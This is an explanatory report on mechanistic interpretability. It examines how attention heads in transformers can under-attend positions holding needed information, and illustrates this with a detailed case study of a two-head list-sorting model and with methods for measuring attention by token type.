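# Attention blind spots in transformers: finding the positions a head ignores and checking whether other heads cover them

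## What an attention head does and when it can be said to ignore a position

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it produces a score for every token that could come next. Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. For each position, a head takes a weighted average of information from the positions it has access to and adds the result to what that position already holds. When a model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary", at least one head has carried the name forward from the first clause.

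A head can also give very little weight, across many inputs, to positions that hold the information it should be carrying. Researchers have no agreed name for such a gap, so this report calls it a blind spot. Looking for blind spots is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. An analyst who finds a blind spot can predict inputs on which the head will supply the wrong information. The model may still answer correctly if another head supplies what the first one missed.

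### The residual stream

The model first looks up each token in a table (the embedding) to get a vector, a list of numbers. That vector begins the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at each position. The layers then add to the stream in order. In a typical layer, a group of attention heads adds its output first, and then an MLP, a block that processes each position separately, adds its own. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers of 12 heads each, and its stream holds 768 numbers per position.

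*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and what one component writes stays there unless a later component cancels it. Because the stream is a sum, an analyst can separate out each head's contribution.

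Some recent models don't use the plain sum. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes the Kimi team's Attention Residuals, which feed each layer a weighted sum of earlier outputs, with weights the model computes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a version that uses fewer resources by summing outputs in blocks of eight and weighting the blocks. In such a model, an early head's output may reach one later layer at nearly full strength and another hardly at all. GPT-2 and the small models that supply most of the evidence on blind spots use the plain sum.

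### Where a head attends and what it writes

Take a query position q, the one that receives information, and a key position k, one that might supply it. Write x(q) and x(k) for the residual stream at each. A head has four matrices of learned weights, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, and works in three steps:

```
score(q, k)  = (W_Q x(q)) · (W_K x(k)) / √d
weight(q, k) = exp(score(q, k)) / Σ_j exp(score(q, j))
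output(q)    = Σ_k weight(q, k) · W_O W_V x(k)
```

The first line computes a query vector from the query position and a key vector from the key position, each of length d (64 in GPT-2 Small), and takes their dot product, which is large when the two match. The second line, the softmax, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one for each query. The third line computes a value vector W_V x(k) at every key position, averages these vectors by weight, and maps the average back into the stream. "Attending to" a position just means giving it a large weight. In GPT-2 and other models that generate text, a mask restricts each query to itself and earlier positions, so ignoring later positions does not count as a blind spot.

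Elhage and colleagues divide the four matrices into two circuits with separate jobs. W_Q and W_K form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. W_V and W_O form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. Elhage and colleagues count the embedding as part of the QK circuit, which makes it a table of scores for every pair of tokens, while Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, uses the name for the inner product of W_Q and W_K. The separation is exact. When a model that contains only attention layers is run again with its attention weights frozen from a first run, its output is a linear function of the input tokens.

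The split limits what a single head can do. Per unit of attention weight, what a head writes from a key position depends only on that position. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, and so must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The head attends to the right position but its output is still partly wrong, so a head's errors don't always come from ignoring a position.

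### Competition for weight

Suppose a query gives three positions the scores 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1.0, which sum to 63.0. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the weights in the third column below. Now suppose there is a fourth position with a score of 5.

| Position | Score | Weight among three | Weight among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| B | 2 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
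| C | 0 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| D | 5 | absent | 0.70 |

A's score is still 4, and A still gets 7.4 times the weight of B. But adding D has reduced A's weight by more than two thirds, and the head's output now comes mostly from D. Many low-scoring positions can have a similar effect. Adding fifty positions with a score of 2 each instead would leave A with a weight of about 0.13.

A small weight can therefore come from a low score or from high scores at other positions, and the attention pattern alone does not show which. The weights depend only on the differences between scores for the same query, so a score of 4 is not high or low in itself. Adding the same constant to every score for a query leaves the weights unchanged, which is why Elhage and colleagues warn that QK entries for different queries are not directly comparable.

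### Heads in the same layer and heads in later layers

All the heads in a layer read the same residual stream, before any of them has written to it, and the layer's output is the sum of their outputs. Two heads in the same layer therefore cannot affect each other's attention or output. If one covers a gap in the other, it does so because of weights learned in training, and it will attend to the same positions whether or not the other head has that gap on a given input.

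A head in a later layer reads a stream to which earlier heads have already added. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before, depend on this. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text and "Harry" appears again, a head in an earlier layer has already marked "Potter" as the token that follows "Harry". A head in a later layer matches the second "Harry" to that mark and raises the score of "Potter". Two heads in the same layer could not divide the work this way, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

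Later layers can also change their output when an earlier head fails or a researcher removes it, which makes good performance after a removal hard to interpret. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they cannot respond to each other's removal in this way.

### Logits, direct contributions and ablation

A model's logits are the final scores it gives to the possible next tokens, and a softmax converts them to probabilities. Each logit is the dot product of the final residual stream with a vector for that token, apart from a rescaling step that analysts usually hold fixed. Because the stream is a sum that includes each head's output, the logit is also a sum, and a head's direct contribution to it is the dot product of the head's output with the token's vector.

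Nanda recommends comparing the logits of two plausible answers rather than studying just one. If a head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary" and 1 to that of "John", it raises the difference by 2, which multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by e², about 7.4. The comparison cancels any effect the head has on names in general. It misses the head's indirect effects, where the head writes information that a later component uses.

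Ablation also measures the indirect effects. The researcher replaces a component's output with something uninformative, runs the rest of the model, and records how much worse the answer gets. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation with its output on another, randomly chosen input.

The choice of replacement value matters. Nanda gives the example of an activation that always lies between 100 and 102. Later layers may rely on it as a constant, so setting it to zero can break the model on tasks unrelated to the component. Using the mean avoids this problem, but the mean may be a value that never occurs in practice. For example, if activations are spread evenly around a circle, their mean is at the centre, where there are no activations. A resampled output is realistic, but it carries information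 about a different input.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from ablating a component into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component supplied. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement, which can make later layers treat the input as a different one or push them into states that never arose in training. To isolate deletion, Li and Janson replaced a component's output with the constant that hurt the model least, and tested this in GPT-2 Small on John-and-Mary sentences. For the median component, the loss with this constant was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of the loss under resampling and 33% of the loss under mean ablation. On that task, then, most of the loss under the three standard methods came from spoofing.

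Ablation is also limited because a drop in accuracy shows that a component matters but gives little evidence of what it does. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, identified the heads and MLP blocks most responsible for each of six tasks in several language models, then removed them. With one of their two selection methods, removing a task's own components reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's components did. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. They found the same pattern with mean ablation as with zero ablation.

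### What counts as a blind spot

A head has a blind spot for a class of positions when those positions contain information needed for the right answer, fetching that kind of information is part of the head's job, and the head repeatedly gives them too little weight across inputs. The head's behaviour on other inputs and its OV circuit show what its job is. For example, a head in a small transformer that sorts lists may have the job of finding the next number in order and copying it. If it does this for most numbers but regularly gives little weight to those in one range, it has a blind spot for that range. The rival at position D in the softmax example would cause a blind spot if it accompanied every member of the class, but not if it appeared only once.

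The condition about the head's job is the weakest of the three, because the job is the analyst's description and isn't labelled in the model's weights. Elhage and colleagues remark that a head may give a token no attention weight because another head attends to it and does the same work. One analyst could call that a blind spot covered by a parallel head, and another could call it a division of labour in which the first head's job never included the token. The choice depends on how the job is described, so an analyst who describes it after seeing the gap can produce a blind spot at will.

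Three other things produce low or useless attention and are easily mistaken for a blind spot. The simplest is that a position has nothing the head needs. This is true of most positions for most queries, and a good head should give them weights near zero.

An attention sink is a position, usually the first, that collects a great deal of attention while contributing little. As Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, attention weights must sum to one, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when no position is relevant. For example, an induction head that finds no earlier copy of the current token attends to the first token, which in effect switches the head off. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) supports this account by reporting that sinks did not form in models of up to a billion parameters that used sigmoid attention, whose weights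 need not sum to one. A head that attends mostly to a sink gives low weight to the rest of the text, but this is a blind spot only if the text contained something for the head to fetch.

Calling a head that attends to a sink "at rest" may understate what it does, though. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, argue that the value vectors at sinks point against those of the other tokens and cancel the noise that would otherwise build up from many small weights. If they are right, the head is reducing noise as well as discarding surplus weight.

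The last look-alike is the reverse of a blind spot: the head attends to the right position and writes nothing useful from it. A large weight on a tiny value vector moves almost nothing, which is why *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed multiplying the weight by the size of the transformed vector. Cunningham and Cirone add direction. In their measure, a position's contribution to the head's output is

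```
weight × (size of its vector / size of the output) × cosine of the angle between them
```

where "its vector" is W_O W_V x(k), and the contributions to one output sum to one. A negative value means that the position pulls against the result. They tested the measure on four language models by deleting the tokens that it ranked highest or lowest and recording how much prediction suffered; it picked out the important tokens better than raw attention weights did, at every deletion rate.

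Attention can also mislead about how much a whole head matters. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among named options and often follows an option's name when it contradicts the description. They compared how much attention went to the names with how much ablation changed the choice. The rank correlation was 0.73 across layers but 0.01 across the model's 448 heads, so the heads that attended most to the names were no more likely than others to matter to the choice.

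## A small case from start to finish: two heads that sort a list

Researchers have worked out in unusual detail how one small transformer with two attention heads sorts lists of numbers. The model has two attention gaps, only one of which is covered by a parallel head. Callum McDougall posed the model as a public interpretability puzzle in October 2023 and published a solution the next month. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, then retrained it under many conditions to study how its heads come to divide the work.

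### The task and the algorithm

The model has one layer, with two heads and no MLP. Each input contains ten different whole numbers from 0 to 50 in random order, then a separator, then the same ten numbers in ascending order. An earlier post by the same researchers, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, gives this example, in which a bar stands for the separator:

```
14 47 15 6 27 41 8 16 4 48 | 4 6 8 14 15 16 27 41 47 48
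```

From the separator onwards, the model has to predict the next token. At the separator the right answer is 4, at the 4 it is 6, and so on until the 47, where it is 48. Training ignores the predictions in the unsorted half, because the next number in a random list is unpredictable.

McDougall found that at each number in the sorted half, the heads attend to the smallest number in the list that is larger than the current one, and copy it to the output. At 16, for example, the larger numbers are 27, 41, 47 and 48, so 27 should get most of the weight. None of the numbers already sorted is larger than the current one, so they do not interfere. At the separator, the heads attend to the smallest number in the list.

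We can write both of a head's circuits as tables indexed by the numbers themselves. In the QK table, each row is a current number, each column is a number the head might attend to, and each entry is a score. Ideally, a row's scores are low up to and including the current number, highest just after it, and steadily lower from there. In the OV table, each row shows how attending to one number changes the logit of every possible output. A head that copies has large positive entries on the diagonal, where the attended number and the output number are the same.

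Qi and Zhong found roughly this form in both tables of a one-head model that sorts ten different numbers between 0 and 14. They trained it at a machine-learning bootcamp in January 2023, and it sorted every possible list. When they allowed repeated numbers, a similar model sorted only 98.6% of random lists, because "the smallest number larger than this one" is the wrong rule when the next number may equal the current one.

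### Two heads, two sets of numbers

The two heads in McDougall's model split the numbers between them, and each is weak on the numbers the other handles. The first handles numbers from about 28 to 37 and matters less to the model's output overall. The second handles most of the others. If the number after 27 in the sorted list is 31, the first head has to supply it, and if it is 41, the second head does. Urdshals and Urdshals call this arrangement vocabulary-splitting.

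The second head either has a blind spot for 28 to 37, which the first head covers, or just has a narrower job, depending on how the analyst describes that job.

Sorting does not require the two heads to split the numbers between them. Bagiński and Kolly (2023), in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*, trained a one-layer model to sort with a single head, and found that the pattern of attending to nearby larger numbers was clearest with one head. In the Urdshals' earlier post, a one-head version of McDougall's model reached 100% accuracy after about 100 training steps. So one head can learn to handle every number, and each of the two heads has a gap because of how training divided the numbers between them.

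### Three close numbers: wrong attention, right answer

McDougall also found a case in which a head attends to the wrong number and the model still gets the right answer. When three numbers x < y < z are close together, like 14, 15 and 16 in the example list, and the current number is x, the head should attend mostly to y, but it often attends more to z. The model usually outputs y anyway, although anyone reading the attention pattern would expect it to skip to z.

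The OV table shows why. Attending to a number raises that number's logit a lot, but it also raises the logits of slightly smaller numbers and lowers those of slightly larger ones. So weight that mistakenly goes to z still raises y's logit, while weight on y lowers z's.

These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose the head puts 0.45 of its weight on y and 0.55 on z. Full attention to y would add 10 to y's logit and subtract 2 from z's. Full attention to z would add 10 to z's logit and 3 to y's.

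| Attended number | Weight | Effect on logit of y | Effect on logit of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0.45 | 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 | 0.45 × −2 = −0.9 |
| z | 0.55 | 0.55 × 3 = 1.65 | 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 |
| Total | | 6.15 | 4.6 |

The correct answer, y, scores 1.55 higher than z, which makes it about 4.7 times as likely. If the head copied each number without affecting neighbouring numbers, z would score 5.5 and y would score 4.5. With the invented entries, y scores higher than z unless z gets more than 63% of the attention weight.

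In this explanation, the head's own OV circuit compensates for an error in its QK circuit, so a correct answer on such an input is no evidence that a parallel head covers the gap. The correction only raises the logits of numbers slightly below the attended one, so it can't help when the right answer is 20 and the head attends to 45.

Larger sorting models have the same mismatch between attention and output. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer models with one head per layer. Some of these models needed only their first attention layer. In those, the most-attended number was sometimes wrong even though the prediction was right, and the head gave more than 4% of its weight to each of about 3.6 numbers on average. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the head selects a handful of candidates,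 and the models' MLPs and output step pick the right one. McDougall's model has no MLP, so its heads' outputs must determine the prediction.

### Large jumps: gaps that no head covers

Lists with a large jump between neighbouring numbers do make McDougall's model fail. McDougall's explanation is that such lists were rare in training, which drew its numbers at random. It is easy to calculate how rare. When ten different numbers come from 51, the chance that a given number and the next one in order are at least g apart is

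```
P(gap ≥ g) = C(52 − g, 10) / C(51, 10)
```

where C(n, 10) is the number of ways to choose ten things from n. About 20% of the gaps are exactly 1, and 12% are 10 or more. Only 0.5% are 20 or more, and about one in 20,000 is 30 or more.

Urdshals and Urdshals measured how their own retrained copy of the model does on the rare cases. They assigned each number to the head that copies it more strongly, which divides the columns of the two QK tables between the heads. They cut each head's columns into blocks by the ranges that the current and next numbers fall in. Blocks that touch the diagonal handle mostly small jumps, while the others are used only when the next number is far off. For each block they recorded how often the training data used it, the model's mean loss there, and the average slope of the scores along a row. A positive slope means that scores fall as the numbers get larger,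 as the algorithm requires.

| Block | Touches the diagonal | Share of predictions | Mean loss | Slope (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 3.3% | 0.039 | 8.2 |
| 3 | yes | 28.0% | 0.037 | 3.6 |
| 6 | yes | 10.7% | 0.022 | 7.4 |
| 7 | yes | 27.0% | 0.031 | 4.3 |
| 9 | yes | 30.1% | 0.033 | 2.6 |
| 2 | no | 0.25% | 0.58 | 3.6 |
| 5 | no | 0.24% | 0.30 | −3.3 |
| 8 | no | 0.41% | 0.62 | 0.04 |
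| 4 | no | 0 | none | −3.7 |

A loss of 0.03 means the model typically gives the right number a probability of about 97%, and a loss of 0.6 means about 55%. So the model is nearly certain in the common blocks and close to guessing in blocks 2 and 8.

The slopes suggest what goes wrong in the attention. In blocks 4 and 5 the scores rise with the size of the number, so the head would give more weight to the larger of two candidates, the opposite of what the algorithm requires. In block 8 the scores are almost flat, so the head gives the candidates nearly equal weight. Block 2 is harder to explain because its slope equals that of block 3, where the loss is low. Urdshals and Urdshals point out that for small current numbers, a row of the QK table runs through blocks 1, 2 and 4 in turn, so blocks 2 and 4 compete with block 1 for weight. The scores within block 2 may be in the right order but too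 low compared with the rest of the row.

Blocks 2, 5 and 8 together account for 0.9% of the predictions and about 13% of the total loss, which we get by multiplying each block's share of the predictions by its loss. Even a perfect fix would have removed only that 13%, so training put little pressure on the model to repair any of this.

These blocks are better candidates for blind spots than the split between the heads. By construction, each block belongs to the head that copies the next number more strongly, so the gap can't be explained by a division of labour that leaves the job to the other head. The high loss also shows that the other head does not make up for the gap. The evidence that the heads under-attend there is indirect, though, because it comes from scores and losses rather than attention weights. The borders of the blocks are also partly a matter of choice, and Urdshals and Urdshals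 say they could have divided block 3 further.

Two other sorting models support the rarity explanation. In Qi and Zhong's one-head model, the largest possible jump is 6, because each list leaves out only five of the fifteen numbers. Only nine of the 3,003 possible sorted lists contain such a jump. For these jumps, the head attended more to the current number than to the correct one, and the list with the highest loss was 0, 6, 7 and so on up to 14. The model still sorted all nine lists, and Qi and Zhong think this is probably because it had seen them all in training.

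Gatmiry and colleagues varied how common different gap sizes were by training models on lists of between 4 and 64 numbers from a vocabulary of 256. The average gap is (256 + 1) / (length + 1), which falls from about 51 at length 4 to about 4 at length 64. They then tested each model on lists with a single large gap. Every model worked up to some gap size and failed abruptly beyond it, and this limit was smaller for models trained on longer lists. Longer training lists helped with small gaps. Among models that relied on one attention layer, those trained on lists of 32 numbers got 89% of predictions right on a run of consecutive integers, while those trained on lists of 64, where small gaps are common, got all of them right. An analyst who knows what the training lists looked like can therefore guess fairly well where to look for a sorting model's failures.

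### How the split forms during training

Urdshals and Urdshals trained the two-head model on 150,000 lists and compared the heads' tables at successive points in training. In the first hundred or so steps, the loss drops steeply and both heads begin to develop a copying diagonal. The loss then barely changes for a while, and the two heads copy overlapping sets of numbers. After around step 1,000, each head's diagonal shrinks to a few unbroken ranges that hardly overlap with the other's, and the loss on ordinary lists falls further.

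The separated solution appears to be simpler than the overlapping one. Urdshals and Urdshals measured this with the local learning coefficient. A lower value means a simpler solution, one where more of the nearby weight settings do about as well. The coefficient rose while the model learned to sort and fell as the heads separated. It fell even without weight decay, which pushes weights to stay small during training. They advise against trusting the coefficient's absolute value, since the theory applies only at an exact minimum that training never quite reaches, but the ordering of values at different stages should hold.

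The number of ranges the heads have depends on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the training lists. Suppose the sorted list contains 10, 12, 15 and the current number is 10. One head handles all three and copies 12 and 15 equally well, so the choice between them depends on the difference between their scores. That difference is the slope of the row times 3, the distance from 12 to 15. If neighbouring numbers are closer together, the slope has to be steeper to produce the same difference in scores.

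Splitting the vocabulary into smaller ranges lets the scores fall more steeply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that scores can fall by 6 across one range. If the range covers twelve numbers, the score falls by about 0.5 per number, and a candidate gets 1.6 times the weight of its next larger neighbour. If it covers six, the score falls by 1 per number and the ratio is 2.7. Small score differences also help to explain why three close numbers cause trouble, since a small irregularity in the table is then enough to put z ahead of y.

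The measurements are consistent with this account. When Urdshals and Urdshals varied the average gap from about 2 to 18, slope times gap stayed nearly constant, with a fitted line rising only from about 0.48 to 0.54. Doubling the length of the lists to 20 numbers, which brings the numbers closer together, produced more ranges. Enlarging the vocabulary to 202 tokens, which spreads the numbers out, produced the same number of ranges, but wider ones. The number of ranges varied by at most one across three random starts. They did not test the account by changing the slopes directly and checking whether the model's best gap size changed too.

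As the heads separated, the loss did not fall on lists with unusually close numbers, which the model had not trained on.

### Attention or copying?

Urdshals and Urdshals identified the split from the OV tables, so it is primarily a gap in copying. Each head's OV table has a strong diagonal only for the numbers in that head's own ranges, so even full attention to a number outside them would do little to raise that number's logit.

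The QK plots in their appendices show that the attention scores also change. As the heads separate, the QK table breaks up into blocks that reflect the ranges in the OV table. In a model that they trained on closer numbers, the QK tables developed a repeating pattern that matched the alternating ranges. The heads therefore specialise in both their attention scores and their copying, and each head has gaps in both. But the plots show scores before the softmax, and a number's attention weight also depends on what else is in the list. The block pattern alone does not establish that a head gives little weight to every number outside its ranges.

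The match can also fail. In the model with 202 tokens, the QK table later developed square blocks whose borders did not always line up with the borders of the ranges, and one head's copying diagonal became positive across the whole vocabulary. Someone who looked only at that model's attention scores could have wrongly concluded that the two heads still divided the copying between them.

The other two gaps are in attention. When three numbers are close together, the QK circuit ranks two of them in the wrong order, but the same head's OV circuit corrects the result. When there is a large jump, the head that copies the next number best has scores that are in the wrong order, flat, or too low relative to the rest of the row, and nothing downstream corrects the error.

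The split also makes coverage harder, because a head still has to put its attention weight somewhere when the next number is outside its ranges. If the next number is 31, for example, the head that handles most of the other numbers might attend to 41 and write it strongly into the output. The head that handles 28 to 37 then has to write 31 strongly enough to outweigh 41.

### When the second head subtracts instead

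Some two-head models lose the split between heads during training. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained on lists with an average gap of 2.2, the heads first separated as usual. Then one head's ranges shrank until they vanished, and its diagonal turned negative across the whole vocabulary while the other head learned to copy everything. The two heads had similar QK tables, but one raised the logit of the attended number and the other lowered it. Urdshals and Urdshals call this copy-suppression, after a similar kind of head that other researchers had found in GPT-2, where the suppressing head is in a later layer.

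The suppressing head subtracts from the copying head's output, so it is not a backup, even though both heads attend to the same numbers. When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the suppressing head's output with its average, the model sorted just as accurately, but its loss rose slightly and its predictions became less sharply peaked. They conclude that the head adjusts the copying head to make the model more confident, which lowers the loss when the model is nearly always right. The ablations show this effect but not how subtracting from the attended number sharpens the final prediction.

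A third outcome is that one head does all the sorting and the other's weights shrink almost to nothing. Which outcome occurs depends largely on how much the gaps in the training lists vary. In one series of experiments, Urdshals and Urdshals kept the average gap between 5.1 and 5.2 and widened the set of gaps they allowed:

| Allowed gaps | Variance of gaps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 11 | 6.8 | one head sorts alone |
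| 2 to 12 | 7.6 | copy-suppression |
| 2 to 19 | 10.5 | copy-suppression |
| 2 to 21 | 10.8 | vocabulary-splitting |
| 2 to 27 | 11.0 | vocabulary-splitting |

In their interpretation, a second copying head is useful enough to justify its weights only when the dataset is varied. But the average gap and the variance do not determine the outcome by themselves. Lists of ten numbers with an average gap of 2.2 and a variance of 2.2 led to copy-suppression, while lists of 23 numbers with the same average gap and a variance of 2.3 led to one head sorting alone.

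Further training can also turn the split into copy-suppression, as it did when Urdshals and Urdshals continued training a split model on lists with close numbers. Training a copy-suppressing model on ordinary lists did not bring the split back. So an analyst can't assume that a two-head sorting model has complementary gaps. It may have one complete head and another that subtracts from it or does almost nothing.

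### Other numbers of heads

The variants show how much the two-head result depends on the details of the model. In the one-head model, the head handles the whole vocabulary. Its OV table eventually develops stripes parallel to the diagonal, meaning that attending to a number affects other numbers at a fixed distance from it. McDougall's account of close numbers relies on a similar effect.

In the three-head model, the heads at first divide the vocabulary among themselves, with the third taking a small share. Later the third head switches to copy-suppression, and the other two end up much like the heads of the two-head model. In the four-head model, the roles keep changing for longer. One head becomes a suppressor early, and the others divide the numbers unevenly. Around step 150,000, one of them expands to copy the entire vocabulary and does most of the sorting, while two others make small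 adjustments. Several heads in this model end up handling the same numbers, so adding heads does not keep producing narrower specialists.

Without weight decay, the two-head model still splits the vocabulary, but less cleanly. The split is clearer for numbers below 20 than for larger ones. This model had the lowest loss of any that Urdshals and Urdshals trained, so a cleaner split is not a sign of better sorting. The split also appeared without layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it, but training was much slower and the model never reached perfect accuracy.

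Gatmiry and colleagues tested how far two heads in the same layer can replace each other. They trained 20 one-layer models with two heads on lists of 16 numbers, making each head large enough to sort on its own. They then removed the less important head from each model, and all 20 models lost most of their accuracy. The copy-suppressing model, by contrast, lost a head without losing any accuracy.

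The drop shows that the model needed both heads, but it probably overstates how much the less important one contributed, because Gatmiry and colleagues counted a list as correct only if every number in it was right. In McDougall's model, the less important head handles only the numbers from about 28 to 37, but 91% of random ten-number lists contain at least one of those. If removing that head caused errors only on those numbers, the model would still fail on about nine lists out of ten. Counting errors separately for each number would show which ones the remaining head could handle.

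## Measuring attention by token type

Urdshals and Urdshals inferred the sorting model's gaps from attention scores and losses. A more direct method is to group positions into types, measure how much of a head's attention each type gets over many inputs, and compare the result with a baseline.

### The procedure

Before looking at any averages, the analyst states the head's supposed job. The statement has to identify the query positions that need information and the key positions that hold it. For a head in the sorting model, the queries are the numbers in the sorted half of the input, and the key for each query is the next larger number in the unsorted half.

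The analyst then labels the query and key positions by type. Some labels depend only on the token, such as "comma" or "number from 28 to 37". Others also depend on the query, such as "the next larger number". Finding a blind spot usually requires combining both kinds of label. For example, a sorting head should attend to 31 when the current number is 27 and the next one is 31, but it should ignore 31 when the current number is 41. Averaging attention over all numbers from 28 to 37 would mix these cases and make the head seem to neglect numbers it was right to ignore. The useful type is "the next larger number, when it is between 28 and 37".

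Token-based labels can miss what a head responds to, because earlier layers add information to a position that isn't apparent from its token. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. Labelling by token would count this as attention to an article. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

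Words split into several tokens are a smaller problem. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) sum the attention to a word's tokens and average the attention from them, so the attention from each word still sums to one.

After labeling the tokens by type, the analyst runs the model on many inputs, saves the head's attention weights, averages them for each type, and compares the averages with a baseline.

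### Formulas and a worked example

For a query q, let K be the positions q can attend to, excluding attention sinks. Let n(q) be the number of positions in K, and n_T(q) the number of those of type T. The averages are over Q_T, the queries that can attend to at least one position of type T.

```
share(q, T)  = Σ_{k in K, type T} weight(q, k) / Σ_{k in K} weight(q, k)

total(T)     = mean over Q_T of  share(q, T)
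per_token(T) = mean over Q_T of  share(q, T) / n_T(q)
even(T)      = mean over Q_T of  n_T(q) / n(q)
ratio(T)     = total(T) / even(T)
```

The total grows with the number of tokens of the type, so a head that spreads its attention evenly gives a large total to any common type. The ratio corrects for this. It is 1 when the type gets its even share and below 1 when it gets less.

The restriction to Q_T matters for rare types. Suppose a head puts half of its attention on quotation marks whenever they are present, but only one input in ten contains them. Their average attention over all inputs is 0.05, so the head appears to ignore them.

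Suppose a query can attend to ten tokens: one start token, two punctuation marks and seven words. The start token gets 0.60 of the attention, the punctuation marks get 0.05 in total and the words get 0.35 in total.

| Type | Tokens | Weight | Ratio with start token | Share without start token | Even share | Ratio without start token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 1 | 0.60 | 6.0 | | | |
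| Punctuation | 2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.222 | 0.56 |
| Words | 7 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.778 | 1.13 |

With the start token included, the head seems to neglect words as well as punctuation. The start token receives 0.60 of the weight, so we exclude it and divide the remaining weights by 0.40. Punctuation then gets 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125 against an even share of 2/9, a ratio of about 0.56, and words get slightly more than their even share. Per token, a punctuation mark gets 0.0625 and a word 0.125. The low figure for punctuation is a blind spot only if this head needs punctuation.

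The formulas above rescale each query before averaging. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, instead pool the queries by dividing the total attention to a type by the total attention to all tokens, leaving out the first token in both sums. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose one query puts 0.98 on the start token and 0.02 on a comma, and another puts 0.20 on the start token and 0.80 on words, with a comma available to both. Rescaling each query gives commas an average share of 0.50, while pooling gives them 0.02 / 0.82, or about 0.02. Pooling better describes what the head moves, because it gives little influence to queries where the head is nearly inactive. But it also plays down queries where the head should have been active and wasn't, and those are the ones that matter for finding blind spots.

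### Choosing a baseline

An even share is a weak baseline for a head with a precise job. In the sorting example, the head at position 16 can attend to 17 positions (the ten unsorted numbers, the separator, and six numbers of the sorted half), so an even share is about 0.06. If the next number got 0.30, its ratio to the even share would be about 5, but 0.30 is far too low if the head normally gives the next number 0.90. A better baseline is the head's own attention to correct targets outside the suspected range.

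When a head's function is less precise, its attention can be compared with that of other heads. Vig and Belinkov measured how much attention each head in GPT-2 Small gave to each part of speech, over 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. One head in layer 9 gave nouns 43% of its attention, compared with an average of 21% across all heads. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head gave more than double the average.

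Distance confounds both comparisons, because many heads favour nearby positions whatever they contain. Vig and Belinkov also measured how often attention linked two words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject. The head with the highest score, 0.42, attended to the previous token almost regardless of the input. In their corpus, a token has a 42% chance of being grammatically related to the one before it, so the head scored well without responding to grammar. They detected this with a second measure, attention variability, which is the average difference between a head's pattern on one input and its average pattern, scaled from 0 to 1. This head's variability was 0.004, the lowest in the model.

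Clark and colleagues controlled for distance by comparing each head with a rule that always picks the word a fixed distance away. In BERT, the best head for linking direct objects to their verbs was right 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the rule. The best head for noun compounds was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 70.2% for the rule, so that result isn't evidence that the head is specialised.

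*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) applies a version of the same control to all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model. Oskin divides a head's attention to a matching position by its average attention at the same distance, and calls the result lift. For matches of a single token, 107 heads had a lift of at least 3. A blind-spot search can use the same calculation to look for token types with a lift well below 1.

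### Attention sinks

The start token in the worked example is a typical attention sink. Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of the attention in GPT-2 Small went to the first token, and for some heads the figure was above 97%. In Mistral-7B, 60% of the attention goes to sinks, with a peak of 84% in layer 2.

Clark and colleagues found the same thing in BERT, where the sink is a separator token that marks the end of each passage. Separators got more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10, although two separators in a text of 128 tokens would get only 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. In the head that links direct objects to verbs, words that were not nouns mostly attended to a separator. Clark and colleagues suggested that a head does this when its function does not apply. From layer 5 onwards, small changes in the attention to separators had very little effect on BERT's output.

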